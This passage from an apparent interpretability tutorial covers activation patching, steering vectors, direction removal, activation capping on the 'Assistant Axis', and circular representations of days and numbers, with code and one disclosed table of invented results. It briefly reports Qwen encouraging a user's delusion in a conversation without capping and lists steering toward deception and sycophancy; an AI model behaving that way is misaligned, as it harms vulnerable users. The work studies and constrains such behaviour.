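They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, which can't fall below zero. Swapping the names had already lowered that probability to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10, which works against the right answer, scored −0.022 on probability, not enough to stand out from the other heads, but they detected it using the logit difference.

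The same contribution to a token's logit can also change the token's probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% in one prompt and from 30% to 76% in another.

Even when names were swapped and the effect was measured by logit difference, patching one head at a time identified only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two names in the first clause instead of the repeated name, almost every technique identified all three. Changing which words to corrupt is an easy second experiment.

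### Where a model looks up facts

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a model recalls facts. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added noise to the tower's name, then restored activations from the clean run to see which ones brought back "Paris". Restoring MLP activations had the largest effect in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that the MLPs there recall facts about the subject.

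Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping subjects, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", gave a far less distinct one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They don't conclude that the noise result is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping words gave the sharper peak.

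Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same MLPs one at a time and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. Several layers may each contribute part of the effect, so a peak around layer 16 doesn't mean that layer 16 holds the fact.

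Meng and colleagues then changed facts by rewriting the weights of a single MLP in the region they had found. Their success looked like strong support for the location. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made edits at many layers and found that the patching results gave practically no indication of which layer was best to edit.

This makes sense because patching tests whether a layer's normal output is enough to restore "Paris", while an edit can override that output. If layer 16 normally adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", an edit at layer 25 that adds 10 to "Rome" will change the answer, even if layer 25 played no part in recalling the original fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the fact, and a patching result can be right about recall even if it fails to predict which edits work well.

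### Attribution patching

Patching every head at every position soon becomes expensive. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from derivatives. Let $f(a)$ be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when we set one activation to $a$. With $a_{\text{corr}}$ and $a_{\text{clean}}$ for its values in the two runs, activation patching measures $f(a_{\text{clean}})-f(a_{\text{corr}})$. If the change in the activation is small, *f* is roughly a straight line between the two, and

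$$f(a_{\text{clean}})-f(a_{\text{corr}})\;\approx\;(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The gradient ∇*f* holds the derivative of *f* with respect to each number in the activation. One backward pass computes this gradient for every activation in the model. The method therefore needs one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two runs, so the total is equivalent to about four runs.

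GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each. For a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 runs, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. For our 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, it is about 540 times faster, which cuts the time on a modest machine from a few minutes to less than a second.

On the name task, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of heads and their queries, keys, values and attention weights. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch replaces much of what the later layers receive and a straight line is no longer a good fit.

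The estimate can also miss an important component. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the weight on "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where *s* is −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. Patching *s* raises the weight from about 0.002 to 0.998. But the slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts an increase of about 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two runs. With *s* at −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, the average slope is 0.069 and the predicted change is 0.83, much closer to the true value of 0.995. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses this idea to score the connections between components rather than the components themselves.

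Nanda recommends using attribution patching to produce a shortlist, then checking it with real patches. This works well if the shortlist's only errors are some unimportant components, but the flat curve example shows how it could omit an important one. One can guard against this by running real patches on all 144 heads across positions, which is feasible in a small model, and using the estimates only for finer detail.

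### Backup heads and false directions

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. The backup name movers had changed their behaviour and taken over.

Backup components make an important component look unimportant in an ablation, because they compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. You can detect this by comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it. If the direct contribution is much larger, you can repeat the ablation with the later heads fixed at their original outputs, so that they can't compensate.

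Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Nanda reports, from evidence he calls anecdotal, that models trained without dropout also seem to have similar redundancy, but less of it.

Patching a single direction within an activation, instead of the whole activation, raises a different problem. One way to choose the direction is to search for the one with the largest effect, which distributed alignment search (DAS) does by training. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

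In a hypothetical model, one activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on these prompts, but if it changed, a later layer would add twice its value to the logit difference. The model gets its answer through some other component.

The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Patching only the direction (1, 1)/√2 replaces the corrupted activation's component along it, −1/√2, with the clean activation's, 1/√2. This adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the corrupted activation, which gives (0, 1) and raises the logit difference by 2. The direction seems to carry the answer only because the patch uses the first coordinate, which tracks the answer but has no effect on the logit difference, to change the second, which has an effect but doesn't track the answer.

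Copying the whole activation exposes the problem in this case, because it gives (1, 0), which has no effect. A direction is suspect if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the entire activation. Difference of means is also safer here, because it gives the direction (2, 0), and patching along that direction has no effect either.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the name task and in factual recall. They also suggested that the same effect helps explain why an edit can succeed at a layer that patching didn't single out.

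In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rejects explanations that seem intuitively right. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. They didn't dispute that a patch can have an effect through an unused route, but they disagreed about when that makes an explanation wrong. For a small experiment, it is enough to report the effect of the full patch next to that of the single direction, and to test the direction on prompts that were not used to find it.

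### Testing circuits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually use a program to search for circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used one such program, EAP-IG, to study how Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small represent whether something is alive. For each model, it kept the smallest circuit that had an average effect of at least 0.85 when its clean activations were copied into the corrupted run. This effect is measured on the same scale as the effect of a single patch.

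*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing such methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. A second part tests how well methods isolate a particular variable within an activation. DAS did best there, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

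A competition based on the benchmark followed later that year. It scored each method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuits of many sizes, so a method couldn't win by doing well at only one size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

But a better score on such a benchmark is only useful if faithfulness is a good measure. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses six kinds of test because the choice of ablation can change or even reverse the ranking of methods. For example, it checks whether the search finds a similar circuit when repeated on different samples of the data.

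*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the more faithful of two circuits is sometimes worse at the task on new prompts. It ran each search method with 30 random seeds and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. For one method tested with zero ablation, in the pairs where the more faithful circuit did worse, its performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower.

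Circuits may also fail on prompts unlike those used to find them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) pointed out that few studies had tested this in detail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 on several versions of the name task, keeping 5% of the connections each time. A circuit found with edge attribution patching on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar sentences, −0.41 with filler text and −0.62 with three people. Even 0.07 is very low on the usual scale, where 1 means full recovery, so these results are better evidence of how poor such a small, automatically found circuit can be than of whether Wang and colleagues' circuit transfers.

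A circuit for the name task can also be tested on the prompts the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 640 of 60,000 prompts, or about 1.1%. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model almost 99% of the time and explain none of its errors. It is easy to report agreement on these prompts separately, but at that error rate it takes nearly 10,000 prompts to collect a hundred errors.

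## Steering and removing a direction

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. An experimenter computes the vector once and can then add it on any prompt, whereas activation patching needs a matched prompt to copy from each time. Steering therefore tests whether one direction has a similar effect on many texts.

### Making GPT-2 sound happier

A good first exercise is to make GPT-2 small write happier text. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, preferably in matched pairs such as "I got the job and called my sister" and "I lost the job and called my sister". The steering vector *v* is the difference of means between the two sets at a middle layer. During generation, you add a multiple of it to the residual stream *h*:

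$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v,\qquad v=\mu_{\text{happy}}-\mu_{\text{sad}}$$

With the model loaded as before, and the prompts in the lists `happy` and `sad`, the code is:

```python
name = "blocks.6.hook_in"

def activations(texts):                       # one row per token, first position dropped
    return torch.cat([model.run_with_cache(t)[1][name][0, 1:] for t in texts])

v = activations(happy).mean(0) - activations(sad).mean(0)
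unit = v / v.norm()
typical = activations(neutral).norm(dim=-1).mean()

def generate(prompt, strength):
    def steer(act, hook):
        act = act.clone()
        first = 1 if act.shape[1] > 1 else 0
        act[:, first:] += strength * typical * unit
        return act
    with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, steer)]):
        out = model.generate(model.to_tokens(prompt), max_new_tokens=40, temperature=0.7)
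    return model.to_string(out[0])
```

Here `neutral` is a list of ordinary sentences, and `strength` is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length. The line that sets `first` avoids a common bug. To save time, the model processes the prompt once and then only the newest token at each step, so a hook that always skips position 0 would steer the prompt but none of the generated text.

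The next step is to generate continuations of about 20 new, neutral prompts such as "The train arrived and we", five per prompt at each strength. A second language model, whose prompt omits the strength, then rates how happy each text sounds from 1 to 10. It should rate fluency separately, because a text that just repeats "happy" may well get a 10 for happiness.

These are made-up but plausible results:

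| What is added | Strength | Happiness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Happy minus sad | 0.1 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Happy minus sad | 0.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Happy minus sad | 0.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Happy minus sad | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Random vector | 0.2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Formal minus casual | 0.2 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| "I'm in a wonderful mood today." before the prompt | 0 | 6.8 | 7.5 |

The last three rows are controls. The random vector has the same length as the steering vector, so it shows how much adding any vector of that length changes the ratings. It is a lenient control because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. The vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality, is a stricter control because the model uses that direction.

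Comparing steering with a plain prompt tests whether steering is more useful than prompting. In this example, a one-sentence prompt produces most of the same effect without reducing fluency. The experiment would still be informative about the direction, but it wouldn't be a good reason to steer GPT-2 instead of prompting it. With a chat model, the equivalent control is an instruction to answer cheerfully.

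### Layer, positions and size

Researchers usually start at a middle layer and then try the others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested every layer and settled on layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B. The best layer was much the same for many different behaviours. It can be much earlier, however. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings, and the effect peaked at layer 6 of 48. A very late layer is a poor choice for learning about the model, because adding a vector after the last layer only raises the logits of certain words, whatever the text is about.

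Researchers also differ in which positions they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vectors near the start of the prompt, Tan and colleagues at the last token, and others at every token. Steering more positions has a stronger effect but does more damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random subset of positions in Gemma 2 2B and found that perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) and repetition rose with the share of positions steered. The best strength tended to be higher when fewer positions were steered, so the best strength for one set-up doesn't carry over to another.

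The coefficient *c* is hard to interpret by itself because residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer. If *v* has length 5, then *c* = 4 adds a vector of length 20, which is 40% of the stream's length at a layer where that length is 50, but 10% at a layer where it is 200. Dividing the added vector's length by the stream's average length at that layer makes steering strengths comparable across layers.

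Adding a large vector also shrinks everything else in the stream, because the next block rescales the stream to a standard size. If the added vector is at right angles to the original stream and half as long, the total length grows by a factor of √1.25 ≈ 1.12, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 89% of its normal size. If the vector is three times as long as the original stream, the content shrinks to 32%, leaving the model little of the prompt to work with.

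*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy passages, tested eight steering strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence was also falling there. Steering from calm to storm was easier than from storm to calm, which is a reason to test both signs of a vector.

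Such a search is clearest as a plot of effect against fluency, with one point per strength, joined in order of strength. With a good vector, the effect first grows while fluency stays nearly constant, and then fluency drops. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) plots seven kinds of question this way. Its plots of effect against strength stop joining the points once fluency drops to 4.0 or below, so that readers don't count broken text as a success. If fluency is measured by perplexity, it helps to count repeated phrases as well, because a model often assigns high probability to its own repetition.

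### How reliable steering is

Turner and colleagues helped popularise steering in 2023 with vectors made from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued "I hate you because". The continuation changed from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They picked each example as the most compelling of three samples, so this result shows that steering can have this effect, but not how often it does.

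In a test on film reviews, steering Llama 3 8B from negative to positive raised the share of positive continuations from 41.7% to 66.9%, but the measure of disfluency rose from 6.09 to 15.2. Steering did better than prompting on OPT, but OPT is an older model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about chat models.

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering works on each input rather than only on average. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions, and computed each vector as a difference of means between the answers that showed the trait and those that didn't. They then added the vector with multipliers λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured

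$$m(\lambda)=\text{logit}(\text{answer with the trait})-\text{logit}(\text{other answer})$$

Steerability is the slope of *m* against λ. If *m* goes from −2 at λ = −1 to 2 at λ = 1, the steerability is 2. Negative steerability means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. An average hides this. If half the inputs have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 1. So the happiness experiment should also report the share of prompts on which steering raised the rating.

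Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the answer with the trait was labelled "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better for "Yes" than for "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, so balancing alone doesn't prevent this. The vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, though less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

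Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same method to character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a written description of the trait. The model answers questions with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference of means between the two groups of answers. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a trait, for instance to notice when further training has changed a model's character.

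Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried this recipe on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one they wrote five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that discourage it, and combined them with 20 questions to get 200 examples. As they increased the coefficient, the trait at first became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100:

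| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The model clearly has that knowledge, since prompting brings it out. A narrower reading is that a single vector at a single layer doesn't retrieve it. The ranking of the categories is less certain than it appears in the table, because character types reached higher peaks than personality traits in the paper's search over coefficients.

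Steering also produced less relevant text than prompting (an average score of 44.0, compared with about 80) and less coherent text (49.3, compared with about 88). These averages cover all trials, so steering with a well-chosen coefficient might score higher.

Bas and Novak found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples barely predicted whether a steering vector would work (a correlation of −0.045). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between examples was a better predictor, measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. For example, if two pairs have the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with it. The average is sizeable, but neither pair points in that direction. With 32 matched prompts,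 this check takes one line of code and no generated text. The same paper found that steering worked better when the positive and negative activations formed clearly separate clusters.

### What a steer proves and what removal adds

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way. Barez and colleagues likewise treat steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism, since the added vector may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. Turner and colleagues therefore went too far in arguing that the success of their method demonstrates that models use the information along the direction.

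Suppose the strength of the "happy" direction lies between −2 and 3 on all ordinary texts, and the only later neuron that responds to this direction fires when the strength is above 5. Adding 10 makes the neuron fire on every text, and cheerful words appear. But the neuron never fires on ordinary texts, so the model never uses the direction on them. Keeping the steered strength within the range found on real happy texts reduces the risk of wrongly concluding from steering that the model normally uses the direction.

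A more direct test is to remove the direction and see what stops working. If *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

This sets the strength along *u* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8), and take one happy and one sad text:

| | Happy text | Strength | Sad text | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0) | 3 | (2, −4) | −2 |
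| After adding 5*u* | (8, 4) | 8 | (5, 0) | 3 |
| After removing *u* | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |

Adding 5*u* to both texts gives the sad text the activation that the happy text had originally, but the two still differ by 5, so later layers can still distinguish them. Removing *u* makes their activations along *u* identical. If the model still treats the two texts differently, the difference must come from some other activation.

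One can apply this to GPT-2 with the earlier prompts "I loved the film. It was" and "I hated the film. It was". Suppose "great" scores 3.0 above "terrible" after the first prompt and 2.0 below it after the second, a gap of 5.0. If removing the happy direction shrinks the gap to 1.0, then 80% of the gap depended on something along that direction. The direction came from prompts about jobs and sisters, so this would also be evidence that it isn't limited to those topics.

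Removing the direction at a single layer is often not enough, because later layers can add it back. The usual remedy is to remove it at every layer and position. As with ablating a head, setting the activation's component along the direction to its average can be safer than setting it to zero.

Removal also needs controls. A random direction is a particularly weak control because removing it changes almost nothing. An activation of length 100 in 768 dimensions typically extends only about 100/√768 ≈ 3.6 along a random direction. Removing the direction of an unrelated concept with a similar spread of strengths is a fairer comparison. The has/have test also shows whether the removal has damaged the model in general.

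As with amnesic probing, if removing a direction has no effect, the model may still use another copy of the information. If adding the direction produces the behaviour and removing it weakens the behaviour on ordinary prompts, there is a good case that the model uses something encoded along that direction. How well we can tell whether this is happiness, rather than praise or exclamation marks, depends on how varied the prompts were.

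### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of intervention to study the helpful character that chat models normally play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus the average of the role vectors.

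A direction similar to the Assistant Axis also emerged without anyone specifying it in advance. It was the direction along which the role vectors varied most, with roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on the character they were told to play. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the lab that developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. Increasing the steering strength may therefore change the kind of effect, not just its size.

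Lu and colleagues also measured where models lie on the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77).

To stop this drift, they used activation capping, which intervenes only when the strength along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

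$$h \leftarrow h-u\cdot\min(h\cdot u-\tau,\;0)$$

With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4, the activation (5, 0) has a strength of 3, so capping adds 1 × *u* and gives (5.6, 0.8). An activation with a strength of 6 doesn't change. Without the minimum, the formula would set every activation's strength to τ, and with τ = 0 it would remove the direction.

Capping had to cover several layers to be useful (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama). With suitable settings, it didn't lower overall performance on four benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation without capping, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusion about awakening an AI. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, the model gave measured answers.

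This is better evidence than steering alone that the direction matters in ordinary use, because the drift happened on its own and preventing it by capping changed the behaviour. However, the evidence comes from a few case studies with simulated users. None of the three models was a mixture-of-experts or reasoning model, and Lu and colleagues think a single direction probably misses part of what makes up the Assistant.

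Anyone can try capping on Neuronpedia. The demo for Lu's *Assistant Axis* (2026) runs default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, on example conversations or the user's own messages. Anthropic warns that some examples refer to self-harm. A simple first test is to ask both versions to play the same character, then ask each for its name and where it grew up.

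## Plotting the geometry of days, months and numbers

Steering vectors and most probes treat a feature as a single direction, but a property with several values, such as the day of the week, may need more than one. Plotting how the model arranges the values can show this and takes less than an hour.

### Seven points on a plot

This experiment uses 20 sentence openings that could end in any weekday, such as "The shop was closed on" and "She has been ill since". Adding each of the seven days to each opening gives 140 texts. You run these through GPT-2 small and save the activation at the weekday's token. The wording has to vary before that token because later words can't affect its activation.

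The next step is to average the 20 activations for each day, using the same openings for every day because the surrounding text has a large effect. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the days formed a circle in Llama 3.1 8B's activations on web texts, but activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When they put all seven days after the same text and subtracted the average of the seven, the scatter fell to 0.23.

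Each average has 768 numbers, so we need principal component analysis (PCA) to plot it. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Seven points have at most six components. With the `last_token` function from the probing experiment and the openings in `templates`, the code is:

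```python
days = ["Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday"]
means = np.stack([last_token([f"{t} {day}" for t in templates], 7).mean(0) for day in days])

U, S, Vt = np.linalg.svd(means - means.mean(0), full_matrices=False)
points = U * S                                  # one row per day, one column per component
angle = np.arctan2(points[:, 1], points[:, 0])  # components 1 and 2
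print([days[i] for i in np.argsort(angle)])
print((S**2 / (S**2).sum()).round(2))           # share of the variation per component
```

The first printed line lists the days in the order they appear around the centre of the plot. If the model arranges them in a circle, the list should be in calendar order, forwards or backwards, starting from any day.

### Testing the circle

Seven days can be listed in 7! = 5,040 orders. Around a circle, the starting day and the direction don't matter, which leaves 5,040 / (7 × 2) = 360. A random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, so finding the days in that order is good evidence that it isn't due to chance, if you chose the layer and the components before looking.

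The evidence is much weaker if you searched for the best plot. Plotting three pairs of components at each of 12 layers gives 36 plots. If they were independent, the probability that at least one showed the calendar order by chance would be 1 − (359/360)³⁶, or about 10%. With all 15 pairs of components, the probability would be 39%.

Plots from neighbouring layers usually look alike, so these figures are too pessimistic. You can get an exact figure by counting the different orders among all the plots you looked at. If the 36 plots show only four orders, random day labels would match one of them with probability 4/360, or about 1%.

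You can also avoid choosing components. Gupta and colleagues found the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full activation space and confirmed that it visited the days in calendar order. A computer can try all 360 routes instantly. Months are a stricter test, since 12 points have almost 20 million possible routes, though "May" is a poor data point because it is also a verb.

However, the right order doesn't prove that the shape is a circle. An arch that starts at Monday and ends at Sunday has the same order around its centre. Arches are common because PCA tends to produce them from any data in which neighbours are similar. If A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 1.4 apart, the three points can't lie on a straight line, so a plot of them has to bend.

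PCA can produce a smooth arch even from a random walk. In one example, the walk starts at zero and adds a new random vector of 768 numbers at each of 100 steps. The first principal component of the 100 points traces roughly half a cosine wave and the second a full one, so they form an arch when plotted against each other. They account for about 61% and 15% of the variation. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that PCA optimises a statistical quantity, which needn't match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

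A circle and an arch differ in the distance between Sunday and Monday. On a regular circle, it equals the distance between any other two neighbouring days. In a random walk of seven points, the two ends are about √6 ≈ 2.4 times as far apart as neighbouring points.

### Why the days form a circle

Word statistics may be enough to explain the circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word embeddings (vectors learned only from such co-occurrences) must then vary as sines and cosines along their principal components.

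Four seasons are enough to see why. Let each season have a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and multiplying it by (0, 1, 0, −1) gives (0, 2, 0, −2). Both vectors are doubled, so they are the two main components and have equal weight. Winter's coordinates are (1, 0), spring's (0, 1), summer's (−1, 0) and autumn's (0, −1), which puts the seasons in order around a circle. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as years, the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

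The predictions matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, because words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, with circles as the simplest case.

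So a circle can form without the model having any use for it.

### Does the model use the circle?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles without deciding in advance to look for days. Using sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA. In GPT-2, separate groups produced circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first reflected how strongly the group responded.

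They then gave models 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get, although it has the circles too.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day, reduced to five principal components, to a point on a circle:

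$$\text{circle}(\alpha)=\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

where α is 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Next, they replaced the position for Monday with the one for Wednesday and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model reads the day from the circle, it should now answer "Friday" instead of "Wednesday".

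In the early layers, this intervention had almost as much effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Because averaging had removed any other information about the day, the result is good evidence that the circle is enough for the model to identify the day. The experiment doesn't show how the model computes Wednesday from Monday.

### Addition as rotation

The model might rotate the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a small one-layer transformer trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The task used 113 numbers, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), so 100 + 20 wraps around to 7.

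The network represents each number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*, and adds the angles using identities such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

With *k* = 1, the number 100 corresponds to 100/113 of a turn and 20 to 20/113. Adding them gives one full turn plus 7/113, which is the same angle as 7, the correct answer modulo 113. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks used three to eight values of *k* at once.

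You can train such a network yourself. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and you can use about 30% of them for training, with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the rest for testing. The network first memorises the training sums and does badly on the others. Much later, it suddenly generalises, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism had been growing gradually before this sudden improvement, and that the network later removed what it had memorised.

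You can see the circles by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix along the 113 numbers. A few frequencies should stand out, whereas an untrained network gives a roughly flat spectrum. Other training settings can lead to a different mechanism, so a plot unlike the published one isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models seem to use a related representation for ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B with a line and four circles, with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix:

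$$h_a \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

The matrix *C* turns these nine numbers into an activation. The circle of period 10 represents the last digit, so 37 and 47 share a position on it. The line and the circle of period 100 distinguish them.

A curve with this many parts could fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by patching. They replaced the activation of a number with the value from the fitted curve and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. These are the results for the best layer in GPT-J:

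| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

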